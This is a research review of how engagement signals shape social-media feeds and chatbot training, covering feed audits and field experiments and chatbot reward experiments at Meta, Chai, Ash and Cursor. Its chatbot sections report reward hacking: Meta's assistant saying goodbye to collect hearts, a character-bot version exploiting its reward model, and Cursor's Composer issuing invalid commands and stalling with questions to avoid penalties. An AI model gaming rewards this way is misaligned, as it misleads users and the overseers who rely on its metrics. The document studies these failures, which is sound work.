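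Most people offered an opt-out don't use it. Research on Twitter in 2022, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, found that between 1 and 10 per cent of users opted out of its algorithmic feed. Meta found an even larger effect of defaults with hiding like counts. Only 0.72 per cent of users turned hiding on themselves, but 35 per cent left it on when it was the default. An opt-out probably helps people who feel strongly about being profiled and changes little for compulsive users, who have to make the decision while scrolling.

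The design of the option also matters. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to let Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram keep their choice of a feed without profiling. Until then, the apps reverted to the profiled feed each time a user left and returned.

For minors, the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 come closer to excluding dwell time. They recommend prioritising signals that users provide explicitly, such as chosen topics and survey answers, over signals inferred from behaviour, such as viewing time and clicks. Unlike New York's law, they distinguish between kinds of signal, and they would allow a feed that learns from what a teenager asks for. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission uses them to judge whether platforms protect minors adequately.

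Its enforcement has dealt with product design as much as ranking. TikTok Lite, a version of the app released in France and Spain in 2024, gave users points for tasks such as watching videos. The Commission opened a case on the risk of addiction, and that August TikTok made a binding commitment to withdraw the scheme from the EU. In February 2026 the Commission took the preliminary view that TikTok's main app broke the law through its endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommender. It said that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night. TikTok rejected the findings as false. It can respond before the Commission makes a final decision, and a decision against it could bring a fine of up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover.

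The Commission's suggested changes include effective breaks, gradually disabling the endless scroll, and adapting the recommender. Breaks would also change what watch time measures. If viewers have to choose to continue after every few videos, the minutes that follow are better evidence that they wanted to keep watching, and training a feed on those minutes would reward it less for making it hard to stop.

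## Independent audits and field experiments on feeds

Outside researchers can't change the weights in a company's ranking formula, but they can record what a feed shows and compare it with another selection of posts, pay people to switch feeds, or ask them to install a browser extension that reorders posts before they reach the screen. The studies below measure the combined effect of engagement signals and what happens when something else replaces them. None of them removes a single signal while keeping the rest.

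### The Twitter audit

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared the tweets Twitter's algorithm picked with those users would have seen in a chronological feed. They preregistered their hypotheses and analysis plan, and circulated a preprint in 2023.

In February 2023, 806 US Twitter users installed an extension that recorded the first ten tweets in their personalised feed. At the same moment, the researchers fetched the ten latest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. For each tweet, they judged the author's emotions, reported their own, and said whether it was political and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

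The table gives the average difference between the two feeds in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much the ratings of chronological tweets varied.

| Rating | All tweets | Political tweets only |
|---|---|---|
| Author expresses anger | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Reader feels angry | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Author is hostile to the other political side | | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | | −0.17 |
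| Reader's feelings about their own side | | +0.08 |
| Reader wants tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

If the ratings followed a bell curve, a gap of 0.75 standard deviations would make the average political tweet in the engagement feed angrier than about 77 per cent of those in the chronological one. The researchers had expected the algorithm to make readers happier and less angry, because Twitter checked whether people came back when it tested changes. Readers reported more happiness, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety.

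Both lists depend on whom a person follows, so the gap isn't simply the result of people choosing to follow angry accounts. Twitter had no angry button, and its formula that April used ten predicted kinds of engagement, including retweets and replies. A feed can evidently favour anger without any signal that records it, as one would expect from the calculations on proxy recovery. But the audit doesn't show which of the ten predictions was responsible.

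Replies may be one reason X's feed shows some users posts that conflict with their values. According to *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm*, Democrats on X often reply to such posts, apparently to object, and the algorithm may learn from those replies to show them more. This explanation fits the data but still needs a causal test. If it is right, replies are a better candidate than likes for exclusion from the training objective.

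### Ranking by what users say they want

Milli and colleagues also simulated a third feed. They scored each of the roughly twenty tweets a person rated as 1 if the person wanted tweets like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the top ten. This feed contained less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and hostility between political sides than the engagement feed.

The drop in hostility came almost entirely from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed at roughly the same level, so people apparently dislike hostility mostly when it is aimed at their own side. Readers felt no better about their opponents than they did after the engagement feed.

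This matters because developers often propose stated preferences as the replacement for an excluded signal. Agan and colleagues had earlier found more encouraging results on Facebook, where engagement ranking showed people more posts from their own race or religion and ranking by stated preference reduced this. A preference for one's own political side may be more deliberate, in which case asking people what they want won't remove it. One variant did better in the audit. It broke ties between tweets with the same score by choosing the less hostile ones, which greatly reduced hostile content without showing readers more from their own side.

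The pool had only twenty tweets, half of them picked by the engagement algorithm, so it may have included few civil tweets from opponents to promote. A platform can choose from far more.

The main comparison has limits too. The participants came from a crowd-working site and were younger (53 per cent were aged 18 to 34, compared with 33 per cent in a national survey of Twitter users) and more Democratic than the users in that survey. They rated every tweet, whereas users normally scroll past most of them. The algorithm also influenced the chronological feed, because people find accounts to follow in their ranked feeds. This probably makes the measured gap too small. The ratings seem fairly robust, since labels from GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, gave similar results.

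### Feeds without engagement ranking

Several trials have gone further and given people a feed without engagement ranking for weeks or years. Guess and colleagues tested mostly chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram in 2020 and published the results in 2023. Twitter has kept a random group of users on a chronological feed since 2016. Cunningham and colleagues collect the results, and the last column below combines them:

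| Trial | Change in use | Change in the share of bad content | Implied change in the total seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2020 | −20% time | Untrustworthy sources +70% | +36% |
| Instagram, 2020 | −10% time | Untrustworthy sources +20% | +8% |
| Twitter, long-run holdout | −38% tweets seen | "Marginally abusive" tweets +8% | −33% |

In the first two rows, the last column assumes that the number of posts people saw fell in proportion to the time they spent. On Twitter, a slightly larger share of tweets in the chronological feed were abusive, but its users still saw about a third fewer abusive tweets because they saw fewer tweets overall. Whether that counts as an improvement depends on whether the harm comes from each abusive tweet or from the general tone of the feed.

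These results seem to contradict the audit, which found the engagement feed nastier, for two reasons. First, anger, abuse and unreliable sources are different things, and a careful newspaper report can make people furious. Second, the companies' usual feeds combined engagement predictions with quality terms that pushed down bad sources, so the chronological groups lost some of that protection too.

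Switching to a chronological feed changes much more than excluding one signal does. Setting the angry reaction's weight to zero removes one term from the sum and leaves the others in place, including any negative weights on reports and clickbait. Ordering posts by time removes nearly all the terms and adds a new signal, recency, which favors frequent posters. An account that posts twenty times a day gets twenty times as many places as one that posts once. A trial of a chronological feed therefore can't show even whether a smaller change would increase or reduce a problem such as misinformation. Facebook's chronological feed had more untrustworthy content, but its data scientists found less misinformation after they stopped counting angry reactions.

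Drops in use are also hard to measure in short trials. Cunningham and colleagues report that in an earlier test, Facebook users with a semi-chronological feed were spending 3 per cent less time on the platform after ten days, and that their time was still falling when the test ended.

### When switching the algorithm off changes little

Guess and colleagues found no effect on users' political attitudes or on their hostility towards the other party. This could mean that the algorithm has no political influence, or that its influence persists after the algorithm is turned off. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested the second explanation in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*.

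In 2023 X let people choose between a chronological and an algorithmic feed. Researchers randomly assigned 4,965 US users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 76 per cent had been using the algorithmic feed and 24 per cent the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on separately from the effect of switching it off.

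Switching the feed algorithm on raised engagement by 0.14 SD and moved opinions on policy and current events by 0.12 SD in a conservative direction. Switching it off had no significant effect on political attitudes. Hostility between the parties didn't change in either case.

Gauthier and colleagues' explanation is that the algorithm led people to new accounts, which they kept following after it was turned off. A chronological feed then shows posts from those accounts. Among users who had started on the chronological feed, 11.7 per cent of those who switched to the algorithm followed conservative accounts at the end, compared with 8 per cent of those who stayed.

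The same could happen after a company excludes a signal. If it stops rewarding replies, the feed will still draw on follow lists and histories that years of rewarding replies helped to build. Someone who followed a dozen furious commentators because of the old formula will keep seeing them under the new one. A trial on existing users may therefore understate the exclusion's effect on people who join later.

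The evidence for this is only suggestive. People who had chosen the chronological feed over the default may respond differently from everyone else, and the figures on followed accounts for that group come from only 556 users. About 85 per cent of participants said they had kept to their feed most or all of the time, and lapses would make the measured effects somewhat too small.

### Re-ranking Facebook links with estimated weights

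Milli also led the one study here that varies the weights on individual reactions. To apply the optimal-weight theorem, Milli and colleagues used a data set of about 70 million links that people had shared publicly on Facebook, with counts of each reaction by age, gender and political leaning. They took the links from 2017 with at least 100,000 views in a month, which accounted for 90 per cent of all link views, and ranked them by six reactions: like, love, haha, wow, sorry and angry.

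The researchers compared three sets of weights. In Facebook's own set from 2017, a like had about 4 per cent of the total weight and each of the other reactions about 19 per cent. The second set was based only on value-faithfulness, which is how well each reaction indicates value. The third also accounted for noise in the predictions. They estimated the second and third sets from one month of data and used them to rank the next month's links.

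The top links under the third set had more value to users by the study's measure, less material that fact-checkers had rated false, and better sources than the top links under either of the other sets. The third set gave the most weight to love and wow reactions, while the set that ignored noise gave the most weight to love and like.

The weak point is the definition of value. The researchers counted a love reaction as one unit and valued every other reaction by its correlation with love. They call the choice illustrative, but it favours pleasant links. Readers may be glad to have seen a report on a famine or a corrupt council without giving it a love reaction, so the reactions such reports usually get receive little value. The correlations also use raw counts. A link that ten times as many people see gets roughly ten times as many reactions of every kind, which makes even love and anger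 look related.

The result on value is also partly circular, because the study used the same definition of value to set the weights and to evaluate the rankings. The results on misinformation and sources are a better reason to take the study seriously, because those measures came from fact-checkers and independent ratings.

They don't make a case for excluding anger, however. All six weights differ between the rankings, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from changing anger's weight. The high weight on wow is surprising given Facebook's internal finding that wow was more common on toxic posts and misinformation. No user saw the new rankings, which rely on reactions people gave to posts selected by Facebook's formula. Researchers with access to the data could at least isolate anger's effect by changing its weight from 5 to 0 and keeping the other five fixed.

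### Moving hostile posts down the feed

Newer field experiments reorder posts in the browser, which doesn't require the companies' cooperation. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) studied 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who used X on a computer in the summer of 2024. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts that had at least four. Flagged posts made up about a tenth of what participants saw.

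After three days with the normal feed, the extension moved flagged posts far down for one group and added more of them for another, for a week. Each group had its own control group. Participants rated their feelings about the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm):

| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth to the other party, the day after | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Warmth to the other party, while scrolling | +3.2 | −2.6 |
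| Anger while scrolling (0 to 100) | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness while scrolling (0 to 100) | −3.7 | +4.4 |

The two columns are nearly symmetrical, which makes a chance result less likely. The effects on emotion had disappeared by the final survey, and the experiment was too short to show whether the warmth would last. About three-quarters of participants noticed no change in their experience of X, so few were likely to be giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

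Time spent on X didn't change significantly, and neither did likes or reposts. Political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than milder ones. If that holds generally, giving likes and reposts less weight would demote hostile and milder political posts alike.

The relationship between hostility and engagement in a ranked feed may not hold for posts in general. Cunningham and colleagues warn against inferring such relationships from posts that the feed has already selected. A mild post usually needs to be popular to get into the feed, so the mild posts that users see are unusually engaging. Among all the posts that X could have shown, the hostile ones might still get more engagement.

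### Five rankings on three platforms

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran the largest experiment of this type. Their extension changed the feeds of people who used Facebook, Reddit and X on a computer, from September 2024 to February 2025. Of 9,386 participants, 2,729 kept the normal ranking and the rest got one of five alternatives:

| Ranking | Effect on hostility between parties | Reported experience of the platform |
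|---|---|---|
| Raise posts showing compassion, curiosity or reasoning | Not significant | |
| The same, and lower insults and outrage | −0.042 SD | No significant change |
| Replace political posts with ones that defy party stereotypes | Not significant | −0.064 SD |
| Replace political posts with ones both parties would value | Not significant | |
| Add news from 95 credible sources | −0.044 SD | −0.068 SD |
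| All five together | −0.027 SD | −0.038 SD |

The pooled effect includes a fall of about 1.5 points in the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other. Stray and colleagues equate this with undoing two and a half years of rising hostility. Their arithmetic is fair, but the result mostly reflects how slowly the average gap has grown, at about 0.6 points a year. One-off interventions in other research have moved the same scale by 5.4 points on average, though a feed can repeat its effect every day.

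The researchers preregistered ten outcomes and found significant effects on three. With ten tests at the 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one false positive is about 40 per cent if the tests are independent and there are no real effects. The finding on hostility was only just significant at the 5 per cent level. It is more believable because the effect was in the same direction for all five rankings and Piccardi's team had found something similar.

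Lowering outrage seemed to help where only raising constructive posts had not, but the difference between the two groups was too small to rule out chance. People spent 0.37 minutes a day less on Facebook and 0.2 less on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. A feed tuned for engagement evidently doesn't always keep people longest, so reducing hostility needn't reduce the time they spend on a platform.

### Which experiments changed a signal

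Both browser experiments classified posts by their text, whereas excluding a signal changes what the system learns from users' behaviour. The results show that reducing hostile content can slightly improve people's feelings about their opponents, but not that excluding a signal would reduce hostile content enough to matter. Piccardi's extension cut exposure to flagged posts by 91 per cent, and a change of weights would be unlikely to achieve a reduction nearly that large.

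An experiment on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build feeds, came closer to changing a signal. William Brady and his colleagues gave 2,000 users one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election, according to Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling*. One ranked posts by engagement, one was chronological, and one reduced the influence of accounts that engagement ranking usually favours too much. Northwestern Institute for Policy Research's *Detox for Social Media* reports that, compared with the chronological feed, the engagement feed raised moral outrage and political content by about 37 per cent before the election and nearly 80 per cent after it. The adjusted feed exposed people to less contentious content and still gave them a good experience, according to Northwestern University (2026).

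That third feed limited certain accounts regardless of their opinions or topics. Because it limited accounts rather than a kind of behaviour, it resembles a cap on heavy posters more than a zero weight on replies.

| Study | What changed | Did users see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter audit | Survey answers replaced engagement signals | No, simulation |
| Facebook links | Weights on six reactions | No, simulation |
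| Chronological trials | Nearly all signals dropped at once | Yes |
| Bluesky | Influence of over-amplified accounts | Yes |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Content: hostile political posts | Yes |
| Stray and colleagues | Content: five kinds of constructive post or news | Yes |

Bluesky would be a good place to fill the gap, because researchers who build the whole formula there could run the three-way comparison that nobody has published for Facebook's angry reaction, with replies as the signal to leave out. They could also include a feed in random order, which avoids the bias towards frequent posters that comes from ranking by recency. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users* describes an experiment with such a baseline, in which one alternative ranking made people's factual judgements more accurate than random or engagement ranking did.

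### How small an effect a survey can find

Even that experiment would probably find nothing if it measured only political attitudes. Changes to ranking typically move broad measures such as polarisation and well-being by less than 0.05 SD within six months, according to Cunningham and colleagues. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations at the usual 5 per cent level, an experiment needs about 15.7 / d² people in each of two groups. Surveying the same people beforehand reduces the number, because each person's earlier answer accounts for much of the variation. The last column assumes that the earlier and later answers correlate 0.8:

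| True effect | People per group | With an earlier survey |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 SD | 1,570 | 570 |
| 0.05 SD | 6,280 | 2,260 |
| 0.027 SD | 21,500 | 7,750 |
| 0.01 SD | 157,000 | 56,500 |

If a complete change of ranking has an effect of 0.05 SD, dropping one of many signals might have an effect of 0.01 SD, and only a platform could run a trial large enough to detect that. A null result from a few thousand people is therefore almost no evidence about whether an exclusion affects attitudes. It can rule out a large effect, but few people who know this research would expect one.

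Studies of feeds get clearer results when they measure narrower outcomes. Gauthier's team found an effect of 0.12 SD on views about current events, such as the war in Ukraine, but none on party loyalty. The Twitter audit found a difference of 0.47 SD in expressed anger with 806 people. Piccardi's participants were measurably less angry while scrolling, though their later reports of how often they had felt angry didn't differ. To learn whether an exclusion worked, a team should look first at which posts moved in the feed and how people felt as they read them.

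Trials on a few thousand users do not capture how creators would respond to a platform-wide change. Stray and colleagues expect a larger reduction in hostility if a whole platform adopted their rankings, because journalists and politicians would then gain from being constructive. Active recovery of an excluded signal could instead make the platform-wide effect smaller.

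## Chatbots trained on user reactions: field experiments

Meta randomly assigned users of its chatbot, Meta AI, to the three versions that Han and colleagues trained. The versions differed only in the weight on hearts (0, 0.1 or 0.3), so other differences between them are good evidence of what rewarding hearts does.

### Why Meta chose the heart

Han and colleagues wanted a reaction that was common enough to learn from, plainly positive, and linked to long-term satisfaction. To check the link, they compared users' reactions on their first day with whether they were still active in the second week, adjusting for how many messages and image requests they had sent. Users who gave hearts to a share of replies 10 percentage points higher had 8 per cent higher odds of staying. The same difference in thumbs-up went with 5 per cent higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7 per cent lower odds.

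These are only correlations. Someone who enjoys chatbots will probably press more hearts and also come back more often, whatever the replies are like.

The team trained its reward model for hearts on a million conversations. Given one reply that got a heart and one that didn't, the model scored the first higher 85 per cent of the time. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests. But it was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones, and the team concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone and style.

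### What changed as the weight rose

| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million replies, roughly | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Change in hearts | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Follow-up questions | Usual rate | About half | About half |

The replies became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

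The 28 per cent rise is very unlikely to be due to chance, with a margin of error of about nine points either way. The 9.7 per cent rise is less certain, because its margin of error extends almost to zero and the calculation treats every message as independent, even though one user may send dozens.

Han and colleagues describe the drop in helpfulness as 4 per cent at the lower weight and 16 per cent at the higher one. These figures come from the scores of a reward model trained on annotators' judgments, not from user reports. Percentages of such a score mean little because it has no natural zero. The formula for comparing two replies gives a better idea of the size of the drop. At the lower weight, the gap of 0.07 points means that an annotator would prefer the weight-0 chatbot's reply about 52 per cent of the time. At the higher weight, the gap is 0.25 points and the figure is about 56 per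 cent, which is a real but moderate loss.

A warmer chatbot might also attract more of the chats in which people give hearts. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) describes how scores in chatbot trials can rise because users change what they ask, even if the replies to any given message are no better. This can't fully explain the increase here, because hearts also rose within particular kinds of conversation.

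The published results don't show whether more users stayed, although that was a reason for choosing hearts. Based on the team's own correlation, the rise in hearts from 0.1 to 0.128 per cent of replies (0.028 percentage points) would raise the odds of staying by only about 0.02 per cent.

### Why the chatbot learned to say goodbye

People often put a heart on the last reply of a conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. The reward model learned this association, and training then made the chatbot say goodbye more often in conversations that nobody was trying to end. In one example, a user greeted the chatbot, which replied that it had been nice chatting and wished the user a wonderful day. When another user typed gibberish, the version with a weight of 0.3 said goodbye turn after turn.

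The goodbye and the heart have a common cause:

user is satisfied and about to leave → chatbot says goodbye

user is satisfied and about to leave → user gives a heart

Adding a goodbye doesn't make the user satisfied, so it should earn few hearts. Even if the extra goodbyes had been as popular as the old ones, they would have raised total hearts by only about 2 per cent. Most of the 28 per cent increase must have come from something else, probably the warmer tone. Per million replies, the chatbot said "bye" in roughly 20,000 more and received 280 more hearts.

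Follow-up questions probably became rarer for the same reason. Users tend to answer questions, so a reply that ends with one is seldom the last in a conversation. The reward scored each reply separately, without counting what the user might have said next.

Han and colleagues report no visible reward hacking at a weight of 0.1, because that version didn't repeat its goodbyes. That seems generous, since its goodbyes had nearly tripled and its follow-up questions had halved. As a stricter remedy for later work, they suggest rewarding a predicted heart only when the reply also scores well on helpfulness. This should stop a chatbot from answering a greeting with a farewell, but it would do less about excessive warmth in otherwise useful replies.

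The trial measures the effect of adding a weight on hearts, but not how much training changes hearts when that weight is zero. Han and colleagues found that hearts and helpfulness generally went together, so training for helpfulness alone may also have raised hearts. Comparing the weight-0 version with the same model before this training would have measured any increase.

### Rewards for keeping people talking

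A reward for longer conversations would have discouraged the goodbyes. Chai Research, which runs an app for chatting with fictional characters and virtual friends, tried one early on. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, trained a reward model to predict whether a user would carry on after a reply. The app wrote four replies to each message and sent the one with the highest score. Another reward model predicted whether the user would leave the reply alone instead of pressing a button to get a different one. A 30-day test on new users compared the two, and a combination, with no reward model at all:

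| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users retained at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| User carries on | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

In the company's other tests, conversations became up to 70 per cent longer. But of the three rewards, the one that lengthened conversations most was the worst at bringing users back. Conversation length was a poor proxy even for Chai's own goal of retaining users, and the company didn't measure whether users were better off. A later paper by Chai researchers, *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), still calls user engagement the "main objective function".

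Choosing a chatbot's messages to get replies can make them more provocative. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) used records of people talking to Meta's BlenderBot, generated 20 candidate messages at a time, and picked one based on predictions of how the user would respond. Choosing the message most likely to get any reply raised the share of controversial messages from 17 to 24.5 per cent, and of unfriendly ones from 9 to 12.5 per cent. Choosing the message most likely to get a joyful reply of at least five words cut controversial messages to 8.5 per cent and unfriendly ones to 6 per cent.

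No user saw these replies, and a language model did the labelling, so this is weaker evidence than a live trial. Annotators did prefer the joy-seeking chatbot to the original, but found the answer-seeking one no better. Pang and colleagues caution that a chatbot that avoids controversy may also avoid talking about injustice or a user's bad day. The same caution applies to anger in feeds.

Rewarding a chatbot for heart reactions taught it to end conversations too soon, whereas rewarding it for users' replies gives it an incentive to prolong them. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) argues that companion apps that earn money from engagement have the same incentive when a user tries to leave.

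### The reactions Meta kept out of the reward

The character chatbots that Nie and colleagues built for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger went through 15 versions. The team let continued conversations and thumbs-up clicks help choose training examples, but kept users' reactions out of direct reinforcement learning because of four biases:

| Bias | What the team noticed | Likely effect of rewarding it |
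|---|---|---|
| Delayed feedback | Users skip the thumbs-up on a clarifying question and give it to the final answer | Long answers in place of questions |
| Ending | Users press thumbs-up as they leave, when thanks and good wishes are common | Flattery and farewells |
| Uneven ratios | The balance of positive and negative reactions differs between, say, romantic role-play and image requests | Credit for the type of chat |
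| Earlier turns | A user's mood from earlier in the conversation carries over | Credit that the latest reply didn't earn |

The first two are more dangerous because the chatbot can write a longer answer or a warmer farewell in any conversation. The other two should matter less when training compares several replies to the same message, since those replies share a history and usually a topic. They would matter more if a reply could turn an ordinary chat into a romantic one.

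Nie and colleagues give no measurements for the four biases, so their importance is hard to judge. But the ending bias had already appeared in the heart trial, which used a different product and emoji, and the drop in follow-up questions in that trial resembles the first bias. OpenAI's trouble with thumbs-up ratings, which Nie and colleagues cite, is another example.

### How version 12 failed

Keeping users' reactions out of the reward didn't prevent reward hacking. Before each release, the team measured how often its reward model scored the new version's reply above the previous version's, using conversations from real users and from inside the company. The live test then measured how regularly people used the chatbots (breadth) and how much they used them when they did (depth).

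| Version | Win rate, real users' conversations | Win rate, internal conversations | Breadth | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 63.7% | 65.8% | +2.1% | +3.8% |
| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| 15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.4% | +5.0% |

Version 12 had the best score on users' conversations but the worst result with users. Breadth stayed flat, and depth fell by slightly more than the margin of error. Nie and colleagues conclude that training had pushed the chatbot towards kinds of reply that the reward model couldn't score reliably.

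They responded by setting a target win rate of 60 per cent and a ceiling of 65, and write that later versions kept to the ceiling, but their own figures contradict this. Version 14 reached 68.1 per cent and was one of the most successful releases, and version 11 also exceeded the ceiling. The internal score looks like a better warning, because version 12 was the only one that did well on users' conversations but clearly badly on the others. However, one failure is not enough to show where the danger begins.

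The failure is also weak evidence about users' reactions in particular, because the reward relied mainly on the choices of trained annotators. The paper describes predictions of users' reactions as an extra part of the reward in one place, but elsewhere says the team used them only to choose examples, so it is unclear whether version 12's reward included them. A learned reward built mostly from annotators' judgements can evidently fail in this way too.

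### How engagement came back in

The excluded reactions could also still influence the model indirectly. In a small comparison, Nie and colleagues found that predicted thumbs-up and predicted continuation correlated highly with the annotators' reward model. Both predictions rose from version 7 to version 12. This pattern is consistent with passive recovery, which is unsurprising because the annotators had ranked replies by how engaging they were. Some of the rise may instead have come from the training examples, which the team chose partly using those same predictions.

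Meta still tuned and tested the character chatbots for engagement, and seven of the eight versions released after launch were more engaging than their predecessors, by up to 8.8 per cent in breadth and 19.4 per cent in depth. The exclusion was a way to pursue engagement more reliably. The results don't measure whether people were glad of the extra time.

More recent work at Meta uses engagement without making it a reward. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that predicts whether a user will start another session within six hours. The team runs each candidate chatbot on a fixed set of 4,832 conversations and converts the average prediction into an expected change in engagement. On 113 comparisons from eight later live experiments, this method never predicted a clear gain where there was a clear loss, or the reverse.

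Meta uses this tool to choose between versions saved during training and to adjust the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. The tool's prediction isn't part of the training objective, but using it still favours whichever chatbot brings people back soonest. A change to the system prompt can make a chatbot more engaging without any training.

A substitute signal can even serve an excluded signal's purpose better than the excluded signal itself. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) studied Ash, a mental-health support chatbot. They trained a model to predict 39 user behaviors, such as agreeing, complaining, reporting an insight or coming back days later. They then continued 1,500 real conversations with simulated users, choosing Ash's replies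 according to different combinations of these predictions.

The best-balanced combination used 26 signals. Choosing replies only by whether the user would return gave less than half of that combination's predicted retention, while choosing them only by whether the user would agree with Ash gave 95 per cent of it. A company that left return visits out of its training objective but rewarded agreement would therefore keep almost all of the effect on retention. Agreement is easier to learn from because it comes in the next message, whereas a return visit is days away and depends on many other things.

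Rewards for agreement and similar signals also made the simulated users write shorter messages. Their signs of distress fell, but Zhu and colleagues attribute this to users disclosing less, which is a bad outcome in a mental-health service. Rewarding long messages was no better, because it led users to dwell on their troubles. Simulated users may not behave like real ones, but the team correctly predicted the direction of change in 86 per cent of earlier comparisons in which both the simulation and the live test found a clear change. When Ash's developers trained it on a balanced set of signals and tested it on real users, both retention and signs of progress in therapy increased.

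### One robot under three rewards

The experiments so far differed in chatbot, users and method as well as reward, so their results are hard to compare. In *What you reward is what you learn*, Song, Okafuji and colleagues (2026) kept the robot and the learning procedure the same and changed only the reward. They placed small talking robots beside the floor maps in a Japanese shopping mall, where people asked them for directions or chatted with them.

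The robot could speak slowly, normally or fast, and give concise or detailed answers, which made six styles. After a few tries of each, the procedure used the more successful styles more often and occasionally went back to the others. It ran for 480 interactions under each of three rewards: a user rating of at least 6 out of 7, a conversation that closed with thanks or a farewell, and a conversation with at least two exchanges. (The analysis of the last covers 467 interactions.)

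| Reward | Spoke at normal speed | Gave detailed answers | Most frequent style |
|---|---|---|---|
| High rating | 70% | 67% | Normal and detailed, 50% |
| Proper ending | 53% | 25% | Normal and concise, 31% |
| Two or more exchanges | 25% | 31% | Slow and concise, 42% |

People who rated the robot seem to have liked full answers at an ordinary pace. Rewarding the robot for conversations that ended properly made its answers brief, perhaps because a long explanation leaves more to discuss. When rewarded for further exchanges, it mostly spoke either slowly and concisely or quickly and in detail. Song and colleagues suggest that people had room to ask questions when the robot was slow and concise, and that the fast, detailed speech gave them more to ask about.

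The differences are large, but it is uncertain how much of them the rewards caused. In a separate run, the robot used all six styles about equally often, and fast speech came out best on all three measures. That run took place mostly on holidays and the others mostly on weekdays, so the visitors were different. The procedure can also drop a style too early. In the run that rewarded proper endings, the robot tried fast, detailed speech eight times without success, while the same style succeeded 47 per cent of the time in the separate run. Each reward had only one run, and repeating the runs would show whether the robot settles on the same styles again.

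The reward for a proper ending resembles the one that led Meta's assistant to say goodbye, but it couldn't have the same effect because learning changed only the robot's speed and level of detail, while a language model wrote the words. Limiting what a reward can change is another way to limit the harm from a bad one, though it gives up most of the benefit of training a chatbot.

### Who speaks for users

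Han and colleagues make a reasonable case for learning from users. Hired annotators follow researchers' guidelines, and their preferences may differ from those of the people who use the product. Training a chatbot only on annotators' choices therefore puts the guidelines ahead of what users want.

Nie and colleagues had three annotators compare the same pairs of character chatbot replies and choose the more engaging one. A reward model trained on their choices matched a randomly picked annotator about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for an untrained model. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, the trained model was right about 71 per cent of the time and the untrained one about 67 per cent. This is some evidence that a few annotators are an unreliable guide to what millions of users want, since the three often disagreed with each other.

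But hearts aren't representative of users either, because they are rare and concentrated in emotional chats, recommendations and personal writing. Somebody who gets a correct answer about a tax form and closes the app usually leaves no reaction. Training on hearts therefore gives the most influence to the people who press them and the moments when they do. Star ratings at Chai had a different weakness, since users gave 84 per cent of rated replies the maximum of four stars. A reward model that aimed for four stars had no clear effect on conversation length.

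Some reactions are better evidence than others because the user has to deal with the consequences. A programmer who keeps a bad edit will have to fix it later, so keeping an edit means more than pressing a heart. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its coding assistant Composer on how programmers respond to its work, and can release a new version every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that in a live test, 2.28 per cent more of Composer's edits stayed in users' code, and users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

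Composer still found two loopholes. One arose because Cursor had been excluding training examples in which the assistant issued an invalid command, such as a malformed request to open a file. Composer was therefore never penalized for invalid commands, and it learned to issue them on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting those examples as failures. Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Meta's assistant had learned to ask fewer questions, so a change in how often an assistant asks questions is not a reliable sign of whether its reward is good.

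Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when real people are trying to get something done, because they object when it fails. This argument is persuasive for code, which a programmer can run, but much less so for advice or companionship, where a user who has been flattered or agreed with may notice nothing wrong and press the heart button.

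## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and OpenAI's use of user feedback since

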